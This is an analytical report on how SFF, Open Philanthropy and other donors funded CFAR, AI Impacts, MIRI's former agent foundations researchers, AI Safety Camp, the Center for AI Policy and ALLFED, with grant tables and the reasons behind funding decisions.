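CFAR grew out of a problem at MIRI, whose staff found that many people struggled to think clearly about the dangers of AI. Anna Salamon, who worked there, set out in 2011 to do something about it, and co-founded CFAR with Andrew Critch and two others. Its main product was a retreat of about four and a half days for roughly 25 people, who took small classes and then tried the techniques on problems in their own lives. The classes included:

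- Inner simulator: imagining that a plan has failed and noticing which cause comes to mind first.
- Trigger-action plans: tying a new habit to a specific cue, such as taking the stairs whenever you see the elevator.
- Goal factoring: listing everything an activity is for, then looking for a better way to get each of those things.
- Double crux: finding a question whose answer would change the minds of both people in a disagreement.

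CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020, and charged $3,900 for a workshop. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, a fundraising post from late 2025, CFAR counts about 1,900 attendees at its longer programs, some more than once. Salamon writes there that most donations in those years came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would otherwise help with AI risk.

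### Open Philanthropy's doubts and its exit

Open Philanthropy made its first general grant to CFAR in July 2016, $1,035,000 over two years. It was mainly interested in the workshops as a way to bring talented people into effective altruism. It thought CFAR had played a significant part in founding the Future of Life Institute, another organization concerned with AI risk, and had recruited researchers for MIRI. But soon after deciding on the grant, Open Philanthropy finished its critical review of MIRI, and it then valued that recruiting much less.

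It also considered CFAR's management and operations "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees". Up to $720,000 of the money was for fixing this by raising salaries, hiring someone for operations and paying outside accountants. To get the grant renewed, CFAR would have to publish measures of its impact, improve its financial reports and get better at raising money.

Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) reports that CFAR largely met these conditions and records a renewal of $1 million over two years. This time Open Philanthropy would judge CFAR mainly on whether it could show that its programs led people into better careers.

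The next grant was the last for general support. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2020) describes it as an exit grant of $375,000, made in February 2020 and enough for about a year. Neither funder gave a reason. The most likely reason is that CFAR's evidence about careers did not persuade Open Philanthropy. In the 2020 survey, CFAR had the worst value for money of the organizations whose figures Habryka published, which fits that explanation but does not prove it. However, Open Philanthropy gave another $700,000 through CFAR in 2022 for the SPARC summer program.

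CFAR's other income was falling too. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, compiled by Issa Rice and Vipul Naik, shows that CFAR's fundraiser at the end of 2017 brought in $759,829. CFAR held no fundraiser in 2018, after a volunteer panel it had set up badly mishandled allegations of abuse against a member of the community. Its next fundraiser, in 2019, raised $225,552. Between the two fundraisers, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, gave CFAR $150,000 so that it could avoid major cuts.

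| Year | Open Philanthropy, general support | SFF | Other known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,035,000 over two years | | |
| 2017 | | | Public fundraiser, $759,829 |
| 2018 | $1,000,000 over two years | | |
| 2019 | | $260,000 | Public fundraiser, $225,552; Long-Term Future Fund, $150,000; private donor, $150,000 |
| 2020 | $375,000 | $254,000 | |
| 2021 | | $1,207,000 | |
| 2022 | | $450,000 | |
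| 2023–24 | | | |
| 2025 | | $150,000, according to CFAR | Private donor, $166,000 |
| 2026 | | $5,000 | |

The 2016 grant includes $120,000 for a European version of SPARC. SFF's 2019 figure combines grants of $110,000 and $150,000 from two rounds.

### SFF paid for the quiet years

SFF's table lists about $2.2 million for CFAR's own work. Open Philanthropy was still the larger funder in 2019 and 2020, but in the first half of 2021 SFF recommended $1,207,000 for CFAR, more than for any other applicant in that round. A large funder left and SFF replaced it with more money, which fits the common claim about SFF better than anything in Lightcone's or MIRI's history. But this happened more than a year before FTX collapsed and three years before Good Ventures dropped rationality community work.

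By then CFAR had mostly stopped running workshops. In June 2020, because of the pandemic, it began what an instructor called a sabbatical. Salamon also had doubts about CFAR's whole approach. She had come to distrust projects that ask people for large sacrifices in return for distant benefits that nobody can check. Many of the staff had worked more than 60 hours a week in the hope of such benefits.

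CFAR later described the period as "about five years of hibernation", though it still tried out one-to-one coaching, paid for other people's rationality projects, and ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in the autumn of 2022. Some of its people, including Salamon, worked on smaller retreats through a spin-off called LARC/Bramble. CFAR also kept its venue in Bodega Bay, on the California coast, which lost money because few groups booked it.

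SFF's 2021 and 2022 grants, which totaled $1,657,000, probably funded CFAR through much of this period. That sum would cover more than five years at the rate CFAR planned to spend donors' money in 2026, but CFAR must have spent it faster, since it had only $129,000 left by late 2025. The end of SFF's regular grants after 2022 can't have caused the long pause, which had begun two years earlier, but it may have made a full restart harder.

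Counting SFF's grants by receiving charity hides the gap in its funding for CFAR itself. For 2023 and 2024, the table shows about $4.3 million going to CFAR, all of it for Lightcone and other projects. Over all years, the total is about $10.3 million, nearly five times what SFF recommended for CFAR itself.

The amount SFF gave CFAR in 2025 is also unclear. CFAR reports on a Manifund page that it received $150,000 from SFF in the second quarter of that year, but the table lists no such grant. The money may have been a speculation grant that SFF never added to the table, or a gift made outside the regular round. A private donor gave CFAR slightly more than $150,000 a few months later.

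### A smaller CFAR

CFAR resumed its main workshops in November 2025. About two thirds of the material was old. Much of the rest was about applying the techniques without overriding one's own judgment and motives. The instructors and curriculum developers now all work very part-time for hourly pay, whereas full-time staff did most of that work before 2020. CFAR has also given up its office.

Participants pay between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on their income, and CFAR offers some financial aid. It hoped these fees would roughly cover the cost of the workshops, but the one in November lost about $28,400. A workshop with 25 people paying full price would make a profit. CFAR planned four workshops for 2026 and expected to lose money on them overall:

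| Item | Expected cost in 2026, after income |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Bodega Bay venue, after $200,000 from outside bookings | $85,000 |
| Four workshops, after fees | $130,600 |
| Curriculum development | $25,000 |
| Total | $312,600 |

CFAR gives a lower figure for the venue, $20,000 to $50,000, because it also subtracts what it saves by holding its own programs there. Those savings bring in no cash, so the higher figure better reflects how much money CFAR needed. The $129,000 it had and the $200,000 it hoped to raise would have just covered the total.

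CFAR expected part of that $200,000 to come from SFF, probably as a matching pledge, but SFF's 2025 list includes no pledge to CFAR. Salamon later reported that the fundraiser had missed its goal. CFAR held one of its four planned workshops in January 2026 and scheduled the next for September 30, so it had arranged only two by then. The $5,000 that SFF recommended in 2026 would cover less than a week of the costs in the table.

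As a fallback, CFAR could sell the Bodega Bay venue, which Salamon thinks would pay for a few years at the current budget. She would rather close CFAR than raise money on its old promises again.

Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who left in 2019, commented under the announcement of the workshops' return that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He said that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first, although he thought this had caused no problem for at least 95% of participants. He chose not to give details, and another reader objected that this left CFAR with an accusation it could not answer.

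Salamon's own account supports part of the criticism. She writes that she used to pay most attention to participants who might do AI safety work, donate or spread the group's ideas, and that the workshops tried too hard to do something "to" people. She saw none of this at the November workshop, and the instructors were pleased with the participants' exit surveys. These results are encouraging, but they come from one workshop and were judged mostly by the people who ran it. A donor who shares Sabien's worries would not see CFAR's long pause as much of a loss.

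### AI Impacts

AI Impacts studies questions about the future of AI and is best known for surveys that ask AI researchers what they expect from the technology. Its grants from the two funders were small until 2021:

| Year | Open Philanthropy | SFF |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $32,000 | |
| 2018 | $100,000 over two years | |
| 2019 | | $70,000 |
| 2020 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| 2021 | | $303,000 |
| 2022 | $364,893 | $546,000 |
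| 2023 | $620,000 over two years, and $345,000 for a survey | $341,000 |
| 2024–25 | | |
| 2026 | | $351,000 |

SFF has recommended about $1.67 million in total, more than the $1.51 million on Open Philanthropy's list. SFF recommended more in 2021, when Open Philanthropy made no new grant. It also recommended more in 2022, although some of that money may have arrived the following year.

In 2023, after FTX had collapsed, Open Philanthropy overtook SFF as the larger funder of AI Impacts. It made a two-year grant for general support and, in August, another for an expert survey on progress in AI. If half of the two-year grant counts toward 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $655,000 that year, nearly twice as much as SFF. SFF also stopped funding AI Impacts before Open Philanthropy did, so it did not take over from a departing funder.

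Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 probably did not affect AI Impacts directly. Open Philanthropy had funded AI Impacts' work as research on AI risk, an area Good Ventures still wanted to fund, and the two-year grant was still running. But Open Philanthropy lists no grants to AI Impacts after 2023 and gives no reason.

SFF's figures also overstate how much came from Tallinn. In the second half of 2023, the Future of Life Institute paid $162,000 of the $341,000 and Tallinn paid $179,000 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). AI Impacts had already received $72,000 of Tallinn's share as a speculation grant. In 2026, Moskovitz paid $239,000 and Tallinn paid $112,000. Moskovitz had very likely supported AI Impacts before, through Good Ventures, so most of the 2026 grant, which ended the gap, seems to have come from an earlier donor.

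The two years without new grants were probably less serious than they look. Excluding the survey money, the two funders awarded AI Impacts almost $1.9 million in 2022 and 2023. That averages about $470,000 a year from 2022 to 2025, nearly three times the average of their new awards from 2019 to 2021. AI Impacts could have kept a small team through the gap if it had saved some of the money, but would have had to cut back if it had already expanded to match its 2023 income. The funders' records do not show which it did, or whether it published less.

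### Two different gaps

Each organization had something other than SFF to rely on when the grants stopped. AI Impacts was still due at least a year of money from Open Philanthropy. CFAR had no large funder left, but it owned a venue and needed very little money because it had already stopped most of its work. CFAR now depends on fees, bookings and private donors, and SFF is a minor source of funding.

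AI Impacts and CFAR both received SFF money again in 2026, but AI Impacts got seventy times as much. SFF has not explained the difference, but CFAR had given the recommenders less reason to fund it. CFAR no longer tells donors that its workshops will help with AI risk, which was the main reason they had supported it.

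## Agent foundations researchers after MIRI closed its team

Unlike CFAR and AI Impacts, which lost grants, the researchers on MIRI's agent foundations team lost their employer. MIRI closed the team in June 2024 even though it had enough money to keep it. In 2025 SFF recommended about $1.67 million for agent foundations researchers, all of it from Tallinn. In 2026 it recommended $1.93 million, more than 90% of it from Dustin Moskovitz.

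### A problem about trust

Much AI safety research consists of experiments on existing AI models. Agent foundations researchers ask more basic questions, such as what it means for a system to have a goal, or how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. Standard theories of decision-making treat the agent as standing outside the world, like a chess player looking at a board. A chess move can't change the player's brain, but a real AI system runs on hardware that it might damage, copy or reprogram.

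Abram Demski, who was on MIRI's team, works on the problem of tiling agents. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he describes this as understanding when an agent that can modify itself will keep certain properties, such as a safety rule, or more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam and opens a gate only after proving that this won't flood the town below. It could hand control to a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. Whether it should is surprisingly hard to settle:

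1. The AI can't check every gate the new program will ever open, so it needs a general argument.
2. The obvious argument is that the new program opens a gate only after proving it safe, and whatever the program proves is true.
3. The new program shares the AI's logic, so the AI would have to prove that its own logic never proves anything false.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, rules this out. A consistent logic that can handle arithmetic can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The AI needs that guarantee for gates it hasn't yet considered.

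The AI's own standard forces it to refuse a harmless upgrade. It could accept a program with a weaker logic, but then the next upgrade would need an even weaker one. It could also stop requiring proof, but then it would need some other reason to believe upgrades will preserve the safety rule.

Demski looks for such reasons. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), his first paper on the subject treated self-modification as a special kind of action with known and certain effects. The second allowed that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation. At the dam, one such action would be opening a gate that might cut power to the AI's computer. People face a similar problem with an AI more capable than they are. They can't predict its behavior in detail, so they must trust it on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals.

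### Why MIRI closed the team

Agent foundations had not been MIRI's main focus since 2017, and the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes MIRI's support for the field in 2021 and 2022 as "smaller-scale". In April 2024 MIRI still said it was continuing to support various technical research programs.

Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to work independently. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. As AI advanced, they became increasingly pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in time, and they moved on to other priorities.

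MIRI announced the closure on June 14, the same day as the news that Good Ventures was dropping some fields. The two decisions seem to have been unrelated, and MIRI was not short of money.

MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group that, like AI Impacts, would have MIRI as its fiscal sponsor and spend only money given for its own work. They rejected both options.

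When MIRI (2024) announced the closure on LessWrong, one reader was surprised that it would not even act as a sponsor. MIRI wanted governments to halt the development of advanced AI, and a halt is most useful if somebody uses the extra time to solve the underlying problems. A MIRI staff member replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member personally thought it was good that the research existed.

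Another reader had drafted an open letter against the closure, but after talking with the team decided that the researchers would be better off in their own organization, where they could raise money and choose their own direction, than in one with little hope for their work. A third reader thought the researchers might now attract donors who disliked MIRI's politics.

### Looking for a new home

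No such organization was ready, and Demski wrote in August 2024 that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. He had spent much of his research time that year first on MIRI's decision about the team and then on applying for jobs and grants. He opened a Patreon account, where supporters pay monthly, and readers immediately told him he was asking for too little. The highest option was apparently $50 a month at first, so he would have needed 167 people at that level to earn $100,000 a year. He added a $500 option, and someone promptly took it.

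Grants and donations paid for Demski's work in 2025. By January 2026 he had enough to cover that year and was raising funds for 2027. SFF's table lists no grant in his name, though he may have received SFF money through another group.

The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. Someone involved in it wrote on LessWrong that it had received only "relatively small amounts" and that researchers would probably have to keep applying separately. The writer still hoped someone would start a more structured organization.

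### SFF's grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported the wider field as well as people from MIRI's team. John Wentworth and David Lorell study how different minds could arrive at the same concepts. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) works on a mathematical theory of agents that learn. James Payor's 2026 grant is for research on the foundations of formal verification, or proving that a program behaves as intended. Dovetail is a small research group led by Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow.

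| Recipient | 2024, Tallinn | 2025, Tallinn | 2026, Tallinn | 2026, Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research program | $103,000 | $593,000 | $65,000 | $435,000 |
| John Wentworth | | $258,000 | | |
| AFFINE | | $244,000 | $37,000 | $166,000 |
| David Lorell | | $230,000 | | |
| James Payor | | $202,000 | $9,000 | $198,000 |
| CORAL | | $140,000 | | |
| Dovetail | | | $19,000 | $1,000,000 |
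| Total | $103,000 | $1,667,000 | $130,000 | $1,799,000 |

AFFINE's 2025 figure combines $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for a project on algorithm design.

The 2025 grants suited people without an employer. None was a matching pledge, so the researchers didn't have to find other donors first. About $630,000 came as speculation grants before the round finished. Payor's advance of $210,000 was slightly more than the panel later recommended, and he could keep the difference.

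The grants to Wentworth, Lorell and Payor would each pay for roughly one person for a year at Lightcone's budgeted cost per employee. So SFF was probably the main funder of all three in 2025, unless they had other large grants or used the money to pay several people.

Support on the panel was fairly broad. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the simulated evaluator that averages everyone's opinions directed $342,000 to these researchers. That was 21% of the total they received, compared with 10% for the round as a whole. The Freedom Track directed $691,000 and the Main Track $634,000, while the Fairness Track gave nothing. SFF does not publish individual recommenders' curves, so it is unclear whether Soares, a Main Track recommender, supported any of these applications or had to recuse himself.

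Much of the money went through well-known organizations. Lightcone was the receiving charity for Wentworth and Lorell. MIRI had decided not to sponsor its former team as a group, but it later handled money for Eisenstat's program in the same field, receiving half of the 2025 grant and all of the 2026 grant.

### Open Philanthropy's position

There is little evidence that these researchers turned to SFF because Open Philanthropy had rejected them. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for MIRI's team through its general grants, despite its early doubts about the research. AFFINE apparently formed only after the team closed, so it had no earlier funding to lose.

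It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy had ever funded Eisenstat, Wentworth, Lorell, Payor, CORAL or Dovetail separately, turned them down or considered them. Good Ventures' withdrawal doesn't settle this, because agent foundations was not among the dropped fields that a commenter listed under the Good Ventures announcement, and AI safety in general remained eligible.

Open Philanthropy published its preferences in early 2025, when it invited proposals for technical safety research. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) put expected spending at about $40 million over five months. The accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas. Applicants in the area closest to pure theory had to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that would fail in realistic situations, and to check that real neural networks didn't commonly violate their claims. Work on "conceptual clarity"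 about the risks faced a high bar, and the guide encouraged applicants to choose another area if they could.

The dam problem would be a poor fit because it involves an idealized reasoner that acts only on proofs, and today's AI models don't work that way. Open Philanthropy still saw value in theory. It thought theory might become more necessary as AI advanced, because experiments could cover less of what a system might do, and it was especially eager to fund mathematical work on estimating the chance of rare misbehavior. An agent foundations researcher reading the guide might reasonably have decided not to apply, so Open Philanthropy would have had no application to decline.

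### Is the research worth paying for?

In 2026, AFFINE's organizers held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty people, with Demski among the mentors. Their retrospective, *AFFINE* (2026), argues that nobody can yet state the central problems of aligning a superintelligence well enough for ordinary scientific work to solve them. It also argues that funders and training programs reward results that are quick to produce and easy to judge, so talented newcomers choose problems that already have a clear form, many of which are about controlling much weaker systems.

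The organizers also think AI makes this kind of thinking more valuable. AI models improve fastest on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. People may soon hand much of alignment research to these models, but someone will still have to find the right questions and recognize a bad answer.

A donor can support the work without accepting all of this. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 grant to that group, which supports similar basic research. It describes some of the work as unlikely to pay off but potentially critical in the worst cases, for instance if AI systems prove useless for alignment research or their abilities grow very suddenly. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, because a small grant can be worthwhile even if the research will probably fail.

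Soares and Yudkowsky believe the research is too slow. Their judgment deserves weight because they started MIRI's program and had good reason to want it to succeed. But their objection is mainly about time, so it would lose much of its force if governments halted AI development, as MIRI hopes.

AI assistance could weaken it too. Demski reported that with Anthropic's Claude 4.8, he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress". AFFINE's organizers found the later Claude Fable much better still at mathematical research. But AI helps most once someone has stated a problem precisely, and the organizers say the hard part comes before that.

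Demski thinks secrecy also slowed MIRI's research considerably by depriving it of outside feedback. He now publishes more, so his recent work should be a fairer test of what the field can do.

The other main objection is that outsiders can't tell whether the research is succeeding. During the 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked MIRI which past projects had been great successes and how it knew. An employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the ideas will make any AI system safer.

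Demski currently places most of his hope in Eisenstat's recent theory of concepts, called condensation. He thinks it may help researchers define a goal in a way that survives changes in how an AI understands the world. For example, an AI told to protect a river should still protect it after learning to describe everything in terms of particles. Demski has reviewed the theory in detail, but he is Eisenstat's colleague in a very small field, so his review may not be fully independent.

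*AFFINE* concedes that its organizers can't measure whether they achieved their main goal, which was to free participants from the pressure to produce results. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10, but a donor would have to wait years to learn whether any of them made a discovery. A funder who needs earlier evidence has good reason to prefer other work.

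### Moskovitz's money in 2026

Moskovitz joined SFF's 2026 main round as a second funder and paid $1,799,000 of the $1,929,000 recommended for AFFINE, Eisenstat, Payor and Dovetail. Tallinn is therefore not the only funder willing to support such work. He probably wasn't in 2025 either, since Demski had found grants and donations of his own.

More than half of Moskovitz's contribution went to Dovetail, which had no earlier SFF grant. For the three recipients that SFF had also supported in 2025, his money mostly replaced Tallinn's. Their combined total fell from $1,039,000, all of it from Tallinn, to $910,000, of which Tallinn gave $111,000. If Moskovitz had not contributed, Tallinn might have given more, so the small sums he gave don't show that he had lost interest.

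The researchers still depended on SFF's panel to recommend them, whichever donor paid. AFFINE also sought money through Manifund, where its organizers asked in *AFFINE event prep* for two months' pay at the minimum wage while they prepared a second seminar, planned for January. SFF's 2026 grant to AFFINE was for technical research, which may be why the seminar needed separate funding.

Wentworth, Lorell and CORAL received $628,000 between them in 2025 but do not appear in the 2026 main round. They may not have applied, or the panel may have declined to fund them.

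## AI Safety Camp, the Center for AI Policy and ALLFED: when SFF's grants fell short

Several agent foundations researchers received SFF money within about a year of losing their employer, but other grantees found SFF much less dependable. AI Safety Camp, a training program for new researchers, nearly shut down in 2024 and again in 2025. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that sought binding rules on advanced AI, ran out of money and closed in 2025. SFF's grants to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, fell by 97% between early 2023 and 2025.

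| Year | AI Safety Camp | Center for AI Policy | ALLFED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | | $10,000 |
| 2020 | | | |
| 2021 | $130,000 | | $1,154,000 |
| 2022 | | | $427,000 |
| 2023 | | | $1,159,000 |
| 2024 | $30,000 in speculation grants | $288,000 | $113,000 |
| 2025 | $90,000, plus a matching pledge of up to $110,000 | | $30,000 |

These figures come from the table published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), except the $30,000 for 2024, which AI Safety Camp reported itself. The camp then got nothing in the main round, and SFF's table apparently leaves out advances to applicants that the panel later rejects.

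### A camp without salaries

AI Safety Camp is a three-month online program. People new to the field join small teams and work part-time on a research or policy project, often alongside a job or a degree. Linda Linsefors started it, and Remmelt Ellen has helped run it since the first camp in 2018. It had held eight camps for 251 participants by the end of 2023.

Some of AI Safety Camp's grants had come from FTX. After FTX collapsed, the organizers froze $255,000 in case the bankruptcy estate asked for it back. This was legally safer than the position of Lightcone, which had already spent its FTX money when the estate sued, but it left the camp unable to pay its staff.

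AI Safety Camp wrote in December 2023 that its organizers had frozen a year's salary for three people that June. One of the three had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen decided to run the ninth camp as volunteers. They had $99,000 left from SFF but could spend it only on participants' stipends. SFF's table lists its 2021 grant as general support, so either SFF and the camp agreed on the restriction separately or the money came from a grant missing from the table.

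The organizers published two budgets for a tenth camp. The full version cost $313,000, including $185,000 for stipends. The cheaper version cost $58,000 and paid two organizers for four months, with no stipends or help for teams once their projects had begun.

In January 2024 AI Safety Camp published an appeal titled *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. It then had a €5,000 gift and $7,000 in offers on Manifund, and it would lose the offers unless the total there reached $28,000. Donors eventually gave about $57,000 through Manifund. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024) reports that this was just enough to pay the two organizers for one more camp. The ninth camp had 159 participants, the most so far, and the smallest staff.

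### Who turned the camp down

The camp had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, where Oliver Habryka evaluated the application. He looked mainly at the research leads who would run the planned projects and at their teams, because the camp was starting to rely more on its leads. He was unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding only the few he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant. He still thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp, but he found the new research leads markedly worse than those of past years.

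According to the organizers, Habryka was also their main evaluator at SFF. The two funders had separate money, but applying to both didn't get the camp much of a second opinion.

Open Philanthropy was a less likely source from the start. Ellen explained under the December 2023 appeal that its programs for training new people mostly supported university courses, individuals early in their careers, or groups that identified highly talented young people. The camp did none of these, so it had not applied to those programs. It had sent Open Philanthropy one brief application in early 2023, asking it to replace the frozen FTX money. Open Philanthropy refused, as it had refused Lightcone's request for money to return to FTX's creditors. Ellen had heard that another training group had to choose research topics Open Philanthropy's staff liked, which he and Linsefors were unwilling to do. He also thought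 he had hurt the camp's chances by harshly criticizing Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI companies.

Open Philanthropy evaluated AI Safety Camp and decided not to fund it. Some people assumed this was because the camp's leadership had been involved in protests by a group called Stop AI. The head of the responsible Open Philanthropy team denied this and said that involvement in protests was unlikely to matter much in decisions about training programs.

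SFF's refusal in 2024 had more to do with that year's events. AI Safety Camp reported two pieces of feedback. One came from a person who was "a big believer in this project" and wanted it to get a lot of support. The other was a general explanation that SFF had about 100 projects to consider and that money was tighter because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the rationalist community. The camp had received nothing from Open Philanthropy, but Good Ventures' decision may still have hurt it, because groups that had lost funding were now competing for Tallinn's money.

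A lack of money can't fully explain the shortfall. The 2024 round paid out $19.86 million, well above the Survival and Flourishing Fund's upper estimate of $15 million. The panel also had money for training but preferred to spend it elsewhere, granting $639,000 to MATS, a more selective program that trains researchers full-time.

### Critics and alumni

The longest argument about the camp's quality took place under the January 2024 appeal. One critic guessed that there was more than a 30% chance that funders had a good reason not to support the camp. The critic argued that MATS had become more prestigious, so the best applicants would probably go there. The camp listed only two papers from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop, although its latest edition had 52 participants.

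Linsefors answered that the camp had a different aim from MATS, which takes the strongest applicants and matches them with a small number of well-known mentors. She said this leaves out hundreds of people who would benefit from training and dozens who could lead a project. The camp deliberately takes many of them, and some later get into MATS. She regarded papers as a side effect, since most of the value was in what people learned. A former participant pointed out that the camp's list had only eight papers, so the rate had not fallen much. The critic found part of this "pretty reassuring".

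One participant from 2021–22 thought MATS had helped him more, but that the camp was probably about 50 times cheaper. If that is even roughly right, the camp could help each participant much less and still be the better use of a small grant.

The critic was also worried about Ellen's judgment. Ellen believes that nobody can make a fully general AI safe, and had often shared the work of Forrest Landry, an engineer who argues this at length. The critic was about 90% sure that Landry's writing was "crankery", and doubted that someone who promoted it could pick good projects. Ellen admitted that he should not have shared some posts, which were unpolished, but asked people to examine the argument before dismissing it. Linsefors, who thinks safe AI is probably possible, chose most of the projects. She accepted any with a reasonable plan and no large risk of harm, on the principle of "lets try everything".

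By early 2025 this had become the main obstacle for at least one possible donor, who had lost confidence in Ellen but would otherwise have considered covering the camp's whole shortfall. Others said Ellen's views had not spoiled the camps they attended. Linsefors pointed out that the camp had lasted largely because Ellen stayed while other organizers came and went, and that nobody was ready to replace him.

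This line of research, which Ellen helped to lead, had started as a camp project, but SFF's panels were more open to it than to the camp. They recommended $170,000 for it in 2022 and $135,000 in the 2024 round, which gave the camp nothing. That brought the research's total from SFF to $305,000, compared with $160,000 for the camp. The 2024 panel also recommended $184,000 for AI Standards Lab, another project that began at the camp. A funder can reasonably wait to see which projects do well and support only those, but somebody else then has to pay for the camp that starts them.

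The organizers' best evidence is their alumni's careers. By early 2025, they had counted 43 alumni jobs in AI safety and ten organizations that alumni had started. Six alumni, including two of its founders, had worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. A researcher there gave the €5,000 that began the 2024 appeal, and thought there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without the camp.

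Such stories can't show how many alumni would have entered AI safety anyway. Using a survey and participants' later careers, Holton and Yagudin estimated in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. With 100 participants a year, that is five to ten new researchers. If a year of camps costs between $60,000 and $300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000.

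Even the highest of these figures is low for bringing someone into a research career, but the evidence behind them is thin. Only five survey respondents said the camp had been pivotal for them, and one of the five co-founded Arb Research, the consultancy that did the study. The camp's organizers commissioned the study, and both of Arb's directors are camp alumni. The organizers asked for an honest evaluation, and Arb gave the main work to someone with no ties to the camp, but one commenter still thought people very rarely say strongly negative things about whoever is paying them.

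Habryka's objection would hold even if the study were neutral, because the study measured past camps and he thought the newer ones were worse. The critic added that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, so a count of new researchers is a poor measure of how much good they do. These points don't show that the camp was a bad use of $60,000, but they explain why a careful funder could look at the same alumni and decline to fund it.

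### SFF comes back

In January 2025 the camp was out of money again. *We don't want to post again* (Ellen, 2025) asked for any amount from $15,000 to $300,000. With $15,000 and some savings, Remmelt Ellen and a new organizer could each live on $18,000 and help ten projects, but they could not run a real camp. With $40,000 they could run the eleventh camp for 25 projects. Linsefors was taking a break from organizing.

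The camp had no shortage of applicants. The tenth camp had received 405 applications, 65% more than the one before, and had limited its stipends to people in low-income countries. The organizers argued that the camp was worth keeping even if the field had enough newcomers for the moment, because rebuilding it after they had taken other jobs would cost more than sustaining it.

SFF then recommended $200,000 in its 2025 round, more than the camp had received from it in all previous years, and the eleventh camp went ahead. SFF reports that the whole sum came from the three Freedom Track recommenders, with none from the Main Track, the Fairness Track or the simulated average of all the evaluators.

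The Freedom Track directed $3.29 million in 2024 and $13.99 million in 2025, and that increase may matter more than any change of mind on the panel. Zvi Mowshowitz served on it both times, and he had already called the camp "the gold standard for this type of thing" in November 2024, the year it got no main grant. He meant that it was what he would support if he were going to fund a program for newcomers at all.

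For example, suppose a recommender values the first dollar to a camp at 4 points, and the value of each additional dollar falls linearly to zero at $800,000. In the first year, her money runs out while other applicants still offer 5 points per dollar, so the camp gets nothing. In the second year, she values the camp the same way, but a larger budget lets her fund everything worth more than 3 points per dollar. The value of another dollar to the camp falls to 3 points at $200,000, so she grants it that amount.

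More than half of the real $200,000 was a matching pledge. SFF would pay one dollar for each dollar the camp raised, up to $110,000, if each donor let SFF confirm the gift by email. AI Safety Camp wrote on a donation page that SFF would keep any unmatched money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. Two donors who wanted to support only projects to stop or pause AI gave $15,000 of the first $20,000 raised.

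By early 2026, AI Safety Camp still had $50,000 of SFF's matching pledge to claim before the March 31 deadline, it reported on the EA Forum. It had therefore collected at least $60,000 in matching funds from SFF, in addition to the unconditional $90,000. The camp put the basic costs of its twelfth edition at up to $126,000, so SFF had provided enough for one camp, with a little left over.

SFF was very probably the camp's main funder in 2025. But it had given only $30,000 over the previous three years, when the camp was in most danger. Small donors and unpaid work kept it open until SFF came back.

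### One grant for the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy appears once in SFF's table, with $288,000 in 2024. Its support was fairly broad, with $185,000 recommended by the Main Track, $64,000 by the Freedom Track and $39,000 by the simulated average evaluator. By this measure it was less divisive than AI Safety Camp, which got its entire 2025 grant from one track.

The grant was still small for an organization with an office to staff. At Lightcone's budgeted cost of about $230,000 per employee, it would cover one person and part of a second for a year, or two or three people at half that cost. SFF could help such a group, but the group would also have needed a larger funder.

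SFF was willing to fund political work. In 2024 its main round recommended $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI, and Tallinn gave it another $1 million through the Initiative Committee. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and promotes regulation, got only $142,000 from the 2024 round, about half as much as the Center for AI Policy. A year later the panel recommended $1,635,000 for the institute.

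The Center for AI Policy is not on the 2025 list and might not have had the same luck, but the comparison shows how much a group can lose by closing between rounds. A round takes months, and nobody can know whether the next panel will offer ten times as much or nothing. A speculation grant can arrive sooner, but the center's advance in 2024 was only $10,000.

Two volunteers could run AI Safety Camp for a year because it met online and most of its participants worked for free. A policy group has fewer ways to shrink because its staff need to follow bills and keep up their contacts in Congress, and both are hard to resume after a year away.

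### ALLFED and the cost of uneven grants

ALLFED looks for ways to produce enough food if, for example, smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years. It is not an AI safety or rationalist group, but its grants are the clearest example of how much SFF's support can vary.

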